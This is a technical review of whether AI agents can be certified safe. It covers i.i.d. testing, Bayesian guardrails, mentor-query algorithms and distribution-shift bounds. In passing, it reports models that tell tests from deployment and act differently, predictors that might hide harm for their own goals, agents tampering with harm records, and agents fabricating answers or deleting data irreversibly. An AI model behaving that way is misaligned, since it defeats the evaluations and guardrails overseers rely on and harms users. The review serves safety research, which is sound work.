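Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope. You can be confident that your best friend would not kill you given the chance, even if the chance has never come up. Engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. And an AI system has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it meets, not in every possible one. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, objects that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out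 the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. It also finds no sign in experience so far that AI has a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. A comment on the post replies that even with gradual progress, developers still have to pass from a stage where they can learn from failures to one where failures kill them.

The examples of the friend and the moon landing give good reason to doubt that safe behaviour must break down in dangerous conditions. They do not support δ, because in neither case did the confidence come from a random sample of past chances to commit murder or past moon landings. People trust a friend not to murder because they know the friend's character, and the Apollo engineers relied on physics that holds on the moon as well as on Earth.

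*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a logical version of the problem. Suppose some condition E holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment. Call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so a saferous model fits the data as well as a safe one. If E also holds throughout the safety test, both models get the same score, however many histories the test includes.

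Taken alone, this argument applies too broadly. It is a variant of an old puzzle about learning from experience, and it would count equally against the bolus calculator. It becomes a practical worry only if the model could plausibly behave differently when E fails. A formula with two adjustable numbers cannot detect that it is being tested. But according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an international scientific review, some AI models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, so for those models E could be "this is a test".

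### The reply that every guarantee is conditional

Defenders can answer that all engineering guarantees depend on assumptions, and that it is often enough for those assumptions to be approximately true. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on machines that combine software with physical equipment, such as self-driving cars. They found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees but did not conclude that the guarantees were worthless.

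Thomas and colleagues designed their framework to tolerate some false assumptions. They call the assumptions behind their quasi-Seldonian algorithms "reasonable but false", yet their insulin-dosing algorithm still kept its failure rate well below the allowed limit, δ. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause human extinction, grants that a difference between training and deployment does not by itself prove that a system will fail. The effect depends on what has changed and how robust the system is.

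Arithmetic supports the reply that a policy can stay within its harm limit even when the i.i.d. assumption is false. Suppose a test shows that the harm rate is at most 3%, and the limit is 5%. In deployment, 98% of cases come from the tested distribution and the other 2% could be anything. Even if every one of those new cases ended in harm, the overall rate would be at most 0.98 × 3% + 2%, or about 4.9%, which is still within the limit.

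This tolerance shrinks as the limit gets stricter. If the limit is one harm in a million cases, arithmetic alone can rule out a breach only if untested cases are also rarer than about one in a million. So a departure from the assumptions that hardly matters for a guarantee about refunds could remove all assurance about catastrophes.

Even in reinforcement learning, a guarantee can fail when its assumptions are only nearly true. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that one corrupted history in the data can cause several Seldonian algorithms to badly violate their guarantees. They also designed a more robust algorithm that keeps its guarantee if the user knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted histories. The refund arithmetic likewise works only if someone knows that new cases are at most 2% of the total.

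So the sceptic must show not only that the assumptions are false, but also that the violations are large, unmeasured, or worst where harm is greatest. A large violation uses up the gap between the measured harm rate and the limit, as the fraudsters did. An unmeasured one might be small, but nobody can correct the bound for it. A conditional guarantee is useful to an engineer who can check the conditions, but engineering practice is a weaker precedent here than defenders might hope. In the survey by Li and colleagues, sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels, although a machine's safety often depends on what it can perceive, and few papers stated what they assumed about their neural networks. Li and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions precisely and test them.

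Yudkowsky and Carlsmith argue that violations are worst where harm is greatest. They say developers leave certain cases out of testing because those cases are dangerous, so the gap in the data is not random. For catastrophic harm, this seems to be the sceptic's best argument, because it applies even if untested cases are very rare.

For common and recoverable harms, defenders have the better case, provided someone watches for changes and repeats the test. According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, a new certificate for the language model judges requires one pass over a freshly labelled sample.

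Kaur (2026) makes a similar distinction in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. To predict from a test how a model will behave in deployment, Kaur requires a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and evidence that the model has not merely learned to pass. A sample large enough to be informative about common harms can be too small for rare ones. Suppose a model answers 520 test prompts without any harm. This result shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but it shifts the odds between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 by less than 1%.

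The two sides' remaining disagreements are mostly factual. They disagree about how much deployment conditions differ from the test data, whether anyone can measure that difference, and how much agents change the conditions they were tested under. They also disagree about whether a general agent has a safe policy to fall back on, whether people can define and score harm before it happens, and whether any feasible amount of testing can cover harms that are very rare or irreversible.

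## The case for guarantees built on other assumptions

Some researchers agree with the sceptics that a test on i.i.d. data cannot certify a general agent, but still think provable safety is possible. They look for theorems whose premises are less likely to fail in an open-ended world. One approach is to weigh many theories of the world and block any action that a plausible theory predicts would cause harm. Another is to have the agent, in unfamiliar situations, ask a trusted mentor what to do. Both move the safety check from before deployment to the moment of action.

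### A guardrail based on the most cautious plausible theory

Nobody can test an AI system in every possible context. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions in advance and blocks any that are too risky. But the true risk depends on how the world works, which nobody fully knows. They explain their solution with a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead uses the highest risk that any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the true risk.

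Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail gives them different weights. A theory, i, assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and to harm after any action. The list of theories can be infinite, provided someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before any data arrive, each theory has a prior probability, P(i). After t observations, D_t, Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability,

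P(i | D_t) = P(i) × P_i(D_t) / Σ_j P(j) × P_j(D_t),

where P_i(D_t) is the probability that theory i assigned to those observations. Theories that predicted the data well gain probability at the expense of the rest. Call the true theory i*. The main assumption is that i* is on the list with a prior above zero.

Proposition 4.2 in the paper limits how far bad luck can push down the posterior of the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ,

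P(i* | D_t) ≥ δ × P(i*) at every time t.

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee ever fails. The proof uses the number 1/P(i* | D_t), which does not rise on average when the true theory generates the data. Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory gives heads a 90% chance, and each theory has a posterior of 1/2. The number starts at 2 and would rise to 2.8 after heads or fall to 1.2 after tails, so its average after the toss is still 2. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative quantity like this has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Similarly, a gambler who brings $1 to a fair casino and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100.

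Proposition 4.3 turns this into a limit on harm. For any action u,

P(harm | i*, D_t, u) ≤ the largest value, over all theories i, of P(i | D_t) × P(harm | i, D_t, u) / (δ × P(i*)).

The right-hand side includes a term for the true theory, and by Proposition 4.2 that term is at least as large as the left-hand side. But dividing by such a small number often gives an upper limit above 1, which is useless for a probability.

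Proposition 4.4 avoids the division by making a shortlist. The program ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of α or more makes the shortlist. So if α is below δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at every time t.

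It follows (Proposition 4.5) that, with the same probability, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance that any theory on the shortlist predicts. The guardrail rejects an action if that highest chance is above a threshold, C.

None of these steps requires i.i.d. data. Each theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences, so it can include trends, sudden changes and the effects of the agent's own actions. For the refund agent described earlier, one theory might predict that fraudsters will discover it within a month. The guarantee also covers all times at once, so the failure probability does not add up to kδ as it does when a safety test is repeated k times. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for i.i.d. data, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.

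Suppose the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.01. Then α must be lower than δ × P(i*), which is 10⁻⁸. A theory with a posterior of only one in 50 million would make the shortlist. If that theory gives a 90% chance that sending a certain email will cause a disaster, the guardrail will block the email, even if every other theory predicts no harm. If the leading theory has half the posterior, about 50 million others could share the rest and still make the shortlist, and any one of them could block an action.

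This extreme caution solves the "saferous" problem described earlier, in which no test can tell safe behaviour from behaviour that turns dangerous under new conditions. The guardrail works without identifying the true theory. If the theory that predicts danger is true, it stays on the shortlist with probability at least 1 − δ, and the guardrail then blocks the action when those conditions arrive. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that might tamper with the records of harm. A theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make the same predictions until the first tampering. With a small enough α, both are very likely to be on the shortlist at that point, so the guardrail could prevent the tampering.

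### Whether the prior contains the truth

The guarantee no longer assumes i.i.d. data, but it does assume that the true theory has nonzero prior probability. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. A coin is fair, but the prior includes only two theories, one that the coin lands heads more often and the other that it lands tails more often by the same margin. The posterior will forever swing between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

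Suppose heads stands for harm, the two theories put its chance at 70% and 30%, and α is 0.01. Whenever tails lead by six or more, the 70% theory drops off the shortlist. The guardrail then estimates the risk at 30% when it is actually 50%, and collecting more data doesn't fix the problem.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique of the bound, objects that checking this assumption is circular. Knowing that the list contains the truth about an open-ended world requires verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is most of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. It adds that the guarantee has no weaker version for when the truth is not on the list. This is correct about the proof, although an almost true theory might do well in practice. With i.i.d. data, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth, but a theory can be close overall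 and still badly wrong about rare disasters.

One answer is to make the list of theories enormous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use theories written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They argue that every known scientific model could be expressed this way. For a general agent, it is much more plausible that such a list contains the truth, or something very close to it, than that the data are i.i.d.

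The drawback is a much lower cut-off. Bengio and colleagues use a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory. If each extra bit halves the prior, a 20-bit theory, which is less than three characters of text, has a prior of about one in a million. A theory of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, has a prior near 10⁻³⁰¹. With δ = 0.01, α would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰³, and the shortlist would include almost any theory that the data had not flatly refuted. Users also do not know the prior of the true theory, so they cannot tell whether their α is low enough.

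The 2026 paper also replaces the assumption of a stationary environment with the assumption that the mechanisms behind future events were already at work in the past, as the laws of physics were. This is easier to defend because it lets situations change freely under fixed laws, though a program could still struggle to learn from past data how new kinds of fraudsters will behave.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel take another approach with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the other digits unspecified. A hypothesis has to be right only about the part it covers. Bengio and colleagues list a similar open problem, which is to find bounds that need only partial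 explanations of the data.

### Over-caution and computation

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The agent knows ten yes-or-no features of each lever, but not which features pay. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible sets of paying features as equally likely. If a reward exceeds a certain size, the machine explodes and the game ends, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail.

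With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the predicted risk over all theories. Because each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, so higher settings may work well but are unproven.

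Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when C was 0.1. If every pull carries a 10% risk, 25 pulls have about a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The limit on each action's risk therefore has to be very strict for an agent that takes thousands of actions.

The experiment clearly shows the trade-off between caution and usefulness, but it does not test the main assumption, because the true theory was always on the list. It also avoids the problem of computation, since a computer can easily update 1,024 theories one by one but cannot do that for every theory of an open-ended world.

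The proposed remedy is amortised inference, in which a neural network learns to estimate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens during training. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* presents the bound as part of a research programme built on this idea. Bengio and colleagues point to early successes with causal models and language models, but concede that the shortlist is much harder to approximate than the posterior. A program that samples theories in proportion to their posterior probability would find a theory with a probability of 10⁻⁸ only about once in 100 million draws. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

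In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can allow a margin for error and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. This is sensible, but a safety margin provides a guarantee only if someone can bound the error, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring that error to future work.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different danger. A neural network trained to predict harm might acquire goals of its own and hide harm in order to pursue them. Bengio and colleagues would train the network only to match the posterior on a fixed data set, and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. They then prove that

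(chance that training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which should be rare, and that training does not directly favour such a pattern. These arguments are plausible but do not provide measured values for either number. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit behind the work, describes a "formal safety case", while the paper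 calls its arguments semi-formal.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by the true state of the world. If the data do not reveal a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it. The theorem therefore addresses worries about deception but does not show whether the prior and the data are good enough.

### Asking a mentor for help

Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting over-caution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Other researchers have based guarantees on the mentor, without the list of theories.

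The case for other assumptions starts with irreversible states, which an agent can enter but not leave. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Trial and error fails because the first mistake is permanent. Most theorems about learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or return to the start. Others use a standard that covers only how well the agent does from its current state. An agent trapped in the bad state meets that standard perfectly, because no action available there would do any better.

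Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor instead. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and act for T steps. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step approaches zero as T grows. If regret were √T, for example, the average loss per step would be 0.01 units of reward over 10,000 steps and 0.001 over a million. They also require sublinear queries, meaning that the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

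Low average regret is not enough when mistakes can be catastrophic, since a total regret of √T over T steps could mean 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues (2024) therefore required the agent's total chance of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own, to approach zero as T grows.

The ability to ask for help is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that, without further assumptions, an agent whose number of queries grows sublinearly with time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections. Knowing the right action in one section does not help the agent find the right action in the next, and there are too many sections to ask about. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risks accumulate. The result holds even if the situations are i.i.d.

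The agent also needs to transfer what it learns between similar states. Let μ(s, u) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action u in state s, and let M(s) be the mentor's action in s. Plaut and colleagues assume that, for some constant L,

|μ(s, M(s)) − μ(s, M(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

In words, advice that was safe in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. In their example, if a doctor has explained what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same advice probably applies to a 3.1 mm spot in a similar place.

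The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through states where it previously asked for help because they were unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor chose the proposed action, it finds the one most similar to the current state.
3. If even that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer.
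4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

Eventually, the learning algorithm rarely disagrees with the mentor. When it does, the agent takes the algorithm's proposed action only if the mentor chose that action in a nearby state, so each mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk.

The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It proves that regret and queries can both be sublinear in environments with irreversible states, infinitely many possible states and no resets. The theorem makes the following assumptions.

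- The mentor follows a fixed policy, from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.
- Advice carries over between similar states, as in the formula above.
- The agent can observe the whole state and measure distances between states perfectly.
- The environment cannot concentrate too much probability on a few states. Plaut and colleagues can drop this condition if the class of policies meets a stricter test of simplicity.

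The states do not have to be i.i.d., and the user does not need a harm measure g. The agent never observes its reward or its risk, so the guarantee holds for every definition of harm under which advice carries over. This is an advantage for a general agent because nobody has to list the possible harms in advance, though the guarantee relies on the mentor's competence instead. It makes the agent nearly as safe as the mentor but no safer, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without a mentor who is almost always safe.

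It is reasonable to assume a competent mentor for a surgical robot with a surgeon beside it, but that assumption is harder to defend for an agent that works faster than anyone can follow or writes code its mentor cannot understand.

The theorem's guarantees are also weak in complex environments. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, regret and queries both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. If we ignore constants and other factors, the agent would ask for help on about 3% of a million steps when n is 1, 53% when n is 10, and 93% when n is 100. When n is 10, the main term in the bound on catastrophe rises until T is about 3.6 billion before it starts to fall. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that giving the agent some initial data could improve them considerably. They also say the algorithm is not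 ready for practical use.

Kosoy's earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning combines a mentor with a posterior over hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues report that Kosoy's 2019 theorem assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, and a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Under these assumptions, the agent can eventually do as well as the best possible policy, even if the mentor does not. Plaut and colleagues avoid posteriors because they are so hard to compute, but think it is too early to abandon them.

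For a general agent, similarity may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. Two payment instructions that differ by one digit look almost identical, but one could send the money to a thief. A good description of the situation would place them far apart, but designing that description requires knowing which differences matter. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent needs only a way to recognise unfamiliar states, not the full description, but they acknowledge that recognising them perfectly is a major open problem.

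Current agents are poor at recognising danger. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 agent runs on long tasks. About 75% of the agents' unsafe actions were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The most common unsafe actions were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. The theorem relies on measured distance, not on an agent's sense of danger, so these findings do not refute it. But overwriting a file is routine, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar situations could easily miss the one time when the file is irreplaceable.

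## Whether deployment resembles the test data

The safety test needs i.i.d. data, unlike the Bayesian guardrail and the mentor. Anyone who relies on the test therefore has to know how far deployment may differ from it and how much a given difference weakens the guarantee. Conditions often change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as when new customers arrive, a website moves its search box, or a company replaces a software tool. Agents also change their own surroundings, which is a separate problem.

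### What a shift costs

Let P be the distribution of histories in testing and Q their distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Q consists of a part that it shares with P, which has total probability 1 − d, and a new part with probability d. Suppose every history has a harm score from 0 to 1. The shared part contributes no more harm to Q than P contains in total, and the new part contributes at most d. Therefore

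(harm rate in deployment) ≤ (harm rate in testing) + d.

If a system is certified for a 5% harm rate and the distance between the test data and deployment is 0.2, the harm rate in deployment can be as high as 25%. It reaches 25% if all the new histories are harmful and all the histories they replaced were harmless.

The true harm rate is often lower than the bound. In the refund example, fraudsters rose from 2% of cases to 20%, so d was 0.18. The tested harm rate was 1.6%, which gives a bound of 19.6%, but the deployed rate was 6.8% because the agent caused harm in only 30% of the cases with fraudsters. The bound has to cover the worst case because it uses only the size of the shift.

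To guarantee a harm rate of at most 5% in deployment, the test must show a rate of at most 0.05 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions. If d exceeds 0.05, no test result can guarantee the limit. Small shifts add up over long tasks. If the distribution of results shifts by 0.005 at each step, the distributions of 100-step histories can differ by as much as 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.39.

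*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for unfairness, measured as a difference in outcomes between groups. Unfairness after a shift is at most its original level plus L × B, where B limits the size of the shift and L is the fastest rate at which unfairness can grow as the shift grows. The result holds whatever causes the shift, but the user has to supply B.

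For a language model, B is hard to find. According to *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), prompts are too varied for anyone to estimate their distribution directly, so the paper's method compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise meaning. This is a sensible way to detect a shift, but embeddings alone provide only a lower limit on d, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. Summarising prompts can remove differences between them but never add any, so the distance between two sets of embeddings is never more than the true distance.

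### Forecasting a changing environment

A user who cannot limit the size of a shift may still be able to predict its course. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, built a Seldonian algorithm on this idea. Thomas is one of the authors. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning.)

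Their guarantee concerns a future episode, where an episode is one complete run of the task, such as a day of insulin treatment. Let ρ(π, i) be the expected total reward of policy π in episode i. After t episodes, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(ρ(a(D), t + h) ≥ ρ(π₀, t + h)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The policy it returns must do at least as well as the baseline policy, π₀, in the episode that comes h episodes later.

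If the environment can change arbitrarily, no useful algorithm can provide this guarantee. Two worlds could be identical up to episode t, after which the candidate policy continues to do well in the first but becomes the worst possible policy in the second. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the algorithm returns the candidate equally often in both. To be safe in the second world, it must return the candidate with probability at most δ, so it will nearly always reject the candidate in the first world too.

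Researchers usually exclude arbitrary change by assuming that the environment's rules change only slightly between episodes. Theorem 1 in the paper shows how little this assumption achieves. Suppose each reward lies between −R and R, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. Let ε_P be the largest change per episode in the probabilities of the next situation, added up over all possible situations, and let ε_R be the largest change in any expected reward. Then the performance of any policy changes per episode by at most

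L = γ R ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

If γ = 0.99, R = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and ε_R = 0, then L = 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. Total rewards lie between −100 and 100, so after about 20 episodes the bound allows any value in that range.

Changes this small can do real damage. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, for a total of 100. The environment then changes so that each step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trapping the agent permanently in a state where it loses 1 per step. This counts as a change of 0.001, because one probability falls by 0.0005 and another rises by the same amount. The agent's expected total drops to about 90.6, which is close to the largest drop the theorem allows. Twenty such changes would reduce the total to about 0.5. The theorem's bound of −100 is therefore too pessimistic over a long series of changes, but the agent still loses almost all of its original total.

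Chandak and colleagues instead make an assumption about performance itself:

(performance of π in episode i) = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + noise.

Each φ is a fixed function of time, such as a sine or cosine wave. The weights, w, are unknown and may differ between policies. The noise has mean zero and is independent from one episode to the next. A test that assumes a stationary environment is the special case where the trend is flat.

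Their algorithm, SPIN, has five steps.

1. Split the data, and use the training part to find the candidate with the highest lower bound on its future performance.
2. For each episode in the test part, use importance weighting to estimate how the candidate would have scored.
3. Fit a trend to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
4. Put an interval around the forecast with a method called the wild bootstrap. It takes the gap between each estimate and the trend, flips the sign of each gap at random, adds the gaps back to the trend and fits again. Many repetitions show how much the forecast could vary by chance.
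5. Forecast the baseline policy in the same way, since its future performance is also unknown. Adopt the candidate only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. Each bound may fail with probability δ/2.

Suppose a candidate's estimated score fell steadily from 10 to 6 over the past 100 episodes, while the baseline's stayed at 7. The candidate averaged 8, so a test that assumes stationarity would favour it. A forecast would show that it is already worse than the baseline and still declining.

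The intervals become exact only as the number of episodes approaches infinity, so δ is approximate, as it is with the t-test. SPIN also reuses test data in later tests, which adds another small error.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulated problems, with δ = 0.05. In one, a recommender system served a user whose interests changed with the seasons. In the other, a diabetic patient's sensitivity to insulin changed over time. The speed of these changes ranged from 0 (no change) to 3 (the fastest). The baseline was close to the best policy at the start. For the recommender, the algorithms violated the safety constraint at the following rates, averaged over 1,000 configurations of each algorithm.

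| Algorithm | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecasting without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed stationarity failed most often when change was slowest. Faster change made the estimates noisier, so the results less often reached the confidence level required to replace the baseline. With slow change, they reached it more often, and the test wrongly approved new policies. This is a problem for the claim that a nearly stationary environment is good enough, at least when the new policy has to beat a baseline that is already close to the best.

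SPIN did much better, though it slightly exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds. The recommender was a favourable case because its rewards followed a seasonal cycle, which waves describe well. SPIN kept its failure rate near the target even in the diabetes simulation, which could violate the trend assumption.

Chandak and colleagues state two limits. Performance must not jump, as it might if a robot is damaged, gets new sensors or faces a completely new task. The agent's past actions must also not affect how the environment changes. The paper suggests statistical checks of whether the trend model fits, but these can only show that it fitted past data.

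### When only the mix of cases changes

Sometimes the user knows what will change. In a demographic shift, the proportions of different groups change but everything within each group stays the same. A Seldonian algorithm for this case needs no data from deployment. The user supplies the new proportions, or a range that contains them.

If group j makes up a share q_j of deployment and has harm rate r_j, the overall harm rate is the sum of q_j × r_j over all groups. The test divides δ among the groups, computes an upper bound on each r_j, and uses these bounds to find the highest total for any mix in the user's range.

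In the refund example, suppose 200 of 10,000 test histories involve fraudsters. The observed harm rate is 30% for fraudsters and 1% for everyone else, and with δ = 0.05 the exact binomial upper bounds are about 37% and 1.2%. If the user is sure that fraudsters will never exceed 10% of cases, the worst overall rate is 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 37%, or about 4.8%, and the policy passes a 5% limit. The total variation bound for the same shift is at least 9.6%. If fraudsters could reach 20% of cases, the worst rate would be about 8.4% and the test would return No Solution Found.

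Experiments with language models show that a statistical guarantee can fail when the mix of cases changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studied models that may decline to answer a question. A standard method uses labelled examples to decide when a model is confident enough to answer, so that its error rate on the questions it answers stays below a limit with high probability. When the mix of question groups changed, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With a separate confidence threshold for each group, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials on one set of questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

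This repair works only if someone names the groups in advance and each group keeps behaving as it did in the test. If the fraudsters invent a new trick, their harm rate is no longer 30% and the calculation is wrong. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) reports that most real shifts change several things at once, and that developers of language applications cannot account for every context of use because there are infinitely many.

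### How agents respond to new conditions

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested agents on the same tasks across six versions of the same websites, in styles from different eras of the internet. After they trained a small language model, Qwen-3 4B, on the first version, its success rate was 23.0% on that version and fell steadily to 9.7% on the fifth. Before this training, it had scored between 18.4% and 23.0% on all six versions, so training on a single version made it more sensitive to changes in the websites. When trained on five versions, it scored 29.7% on the sixth, which it had never seen.

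*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested web agents on 355 tasks after they had learned reusable procedures on GitLab, Magento and WordPress. The agents used models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Changes to page layout and code reduced the average success rate from 41% to 35%, and pop-up windows reduced it to 19%. One method's success rate fell from 53.7% on the original sites to 41.8% on other versions or themes of those sites, and to 15.8% when these also had pop-ups.

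These results put a lower limit on d. Success is scored 0 or 1, so a fall of 12 percentage points means the two distributions of histories are at least about 0.12 apart. With the pop-ups added, the distance is at least 0.38. Both distances are more than twice a 5% limit. But the experiments do not measure how often such changes happen. If only 1% of an agent's sessions included them, d would be at most 0.01.

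An agent that fails a task may also do no harm, since it may simply stop when confused. But Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that agents rarely stopped when they should. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools and then changed the tools. In one test, a necessary tool failed and had no substitute. The model trained on successful demonstrations declined to answer in only 0.2% of these cases. A version trained by reinforcement learning often recognised the failure but made up an answer anyway.

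Adding disturbances to the demonstrations raised the refusal rate to 99.6%. It also reduced the loss of accuracy from 50 percentage points to 4 in a test where a familiar tool's description now forbade its use. Developers can therefore prepare agents for many changes. But the added disturbances included fatal tool errors, the same problem used in the refusal test, so the results are weaker evidence about changes that nobody anticipates. All of these experiments used small or inexpensive models, and the best current models may do better.

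General agents may not meet the conditions for either repair. A website usually switches to a new design on a particular day, so an agent's performance on that site can jump, which SPIN does not allow. If an agent works on thousands of sites, its average performance might still change smoothly, since their owners redesign them at different times. But a new version of a tool that the agent uses for every task, or a newly published way of attacking the agent, would affect all its work at once. Users also routinely give general agents completely new tasks, which is one of the cases that Chandak and colleagues exclude.

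Chen, Zhou and Li also prove a guarantee for changing environments, but it limits an agent's average loss compared with a near-best policy, not the chance of adopting an unsafe one. The total loss over K episodes grows roughly as K^(2/3) × (V + 1)^(1/3), where V is the total amount of change. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to K and the bound on the average loss never shrinks, so the guarantee is useful only if change slows down.

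The demographic repair suits an agent with a narrow job and well-understood customers. It is much harder to apply to an open-ended agent, because nobody can list in advance the kinds of tasks it will face or guarantee that each kind will stay the same.

### What would show that conditions are stable enough

An operator can start by keeping whatever it controls the same in deployment as in testing. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four data sets. It kept the tasks the same but varied the temperature, which sets how random a model's outputs are, and the quantization, which is the numerical precision at which a computer stores the model. Tests run on the assumption that deployment would use the same settings substantially overstated reliability. The effect is not universal, since Salem and colleagues found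 their own method robust to quantization. However, they had to recalibrate it to restore its guarantees after a shift in the prompts. A change in the prompts or the settings is therefore a reason to test again.

The most direct evidence about changes outside the operator's control is a random sample of recent deployment histories, scored the same way as the test data. The operator can use it to estimate the current harm rate without measuring d. The sample is better evidence than a program's failure to tell test cases from deployment cases, since the program may have missed a difference that affects the harm rate.

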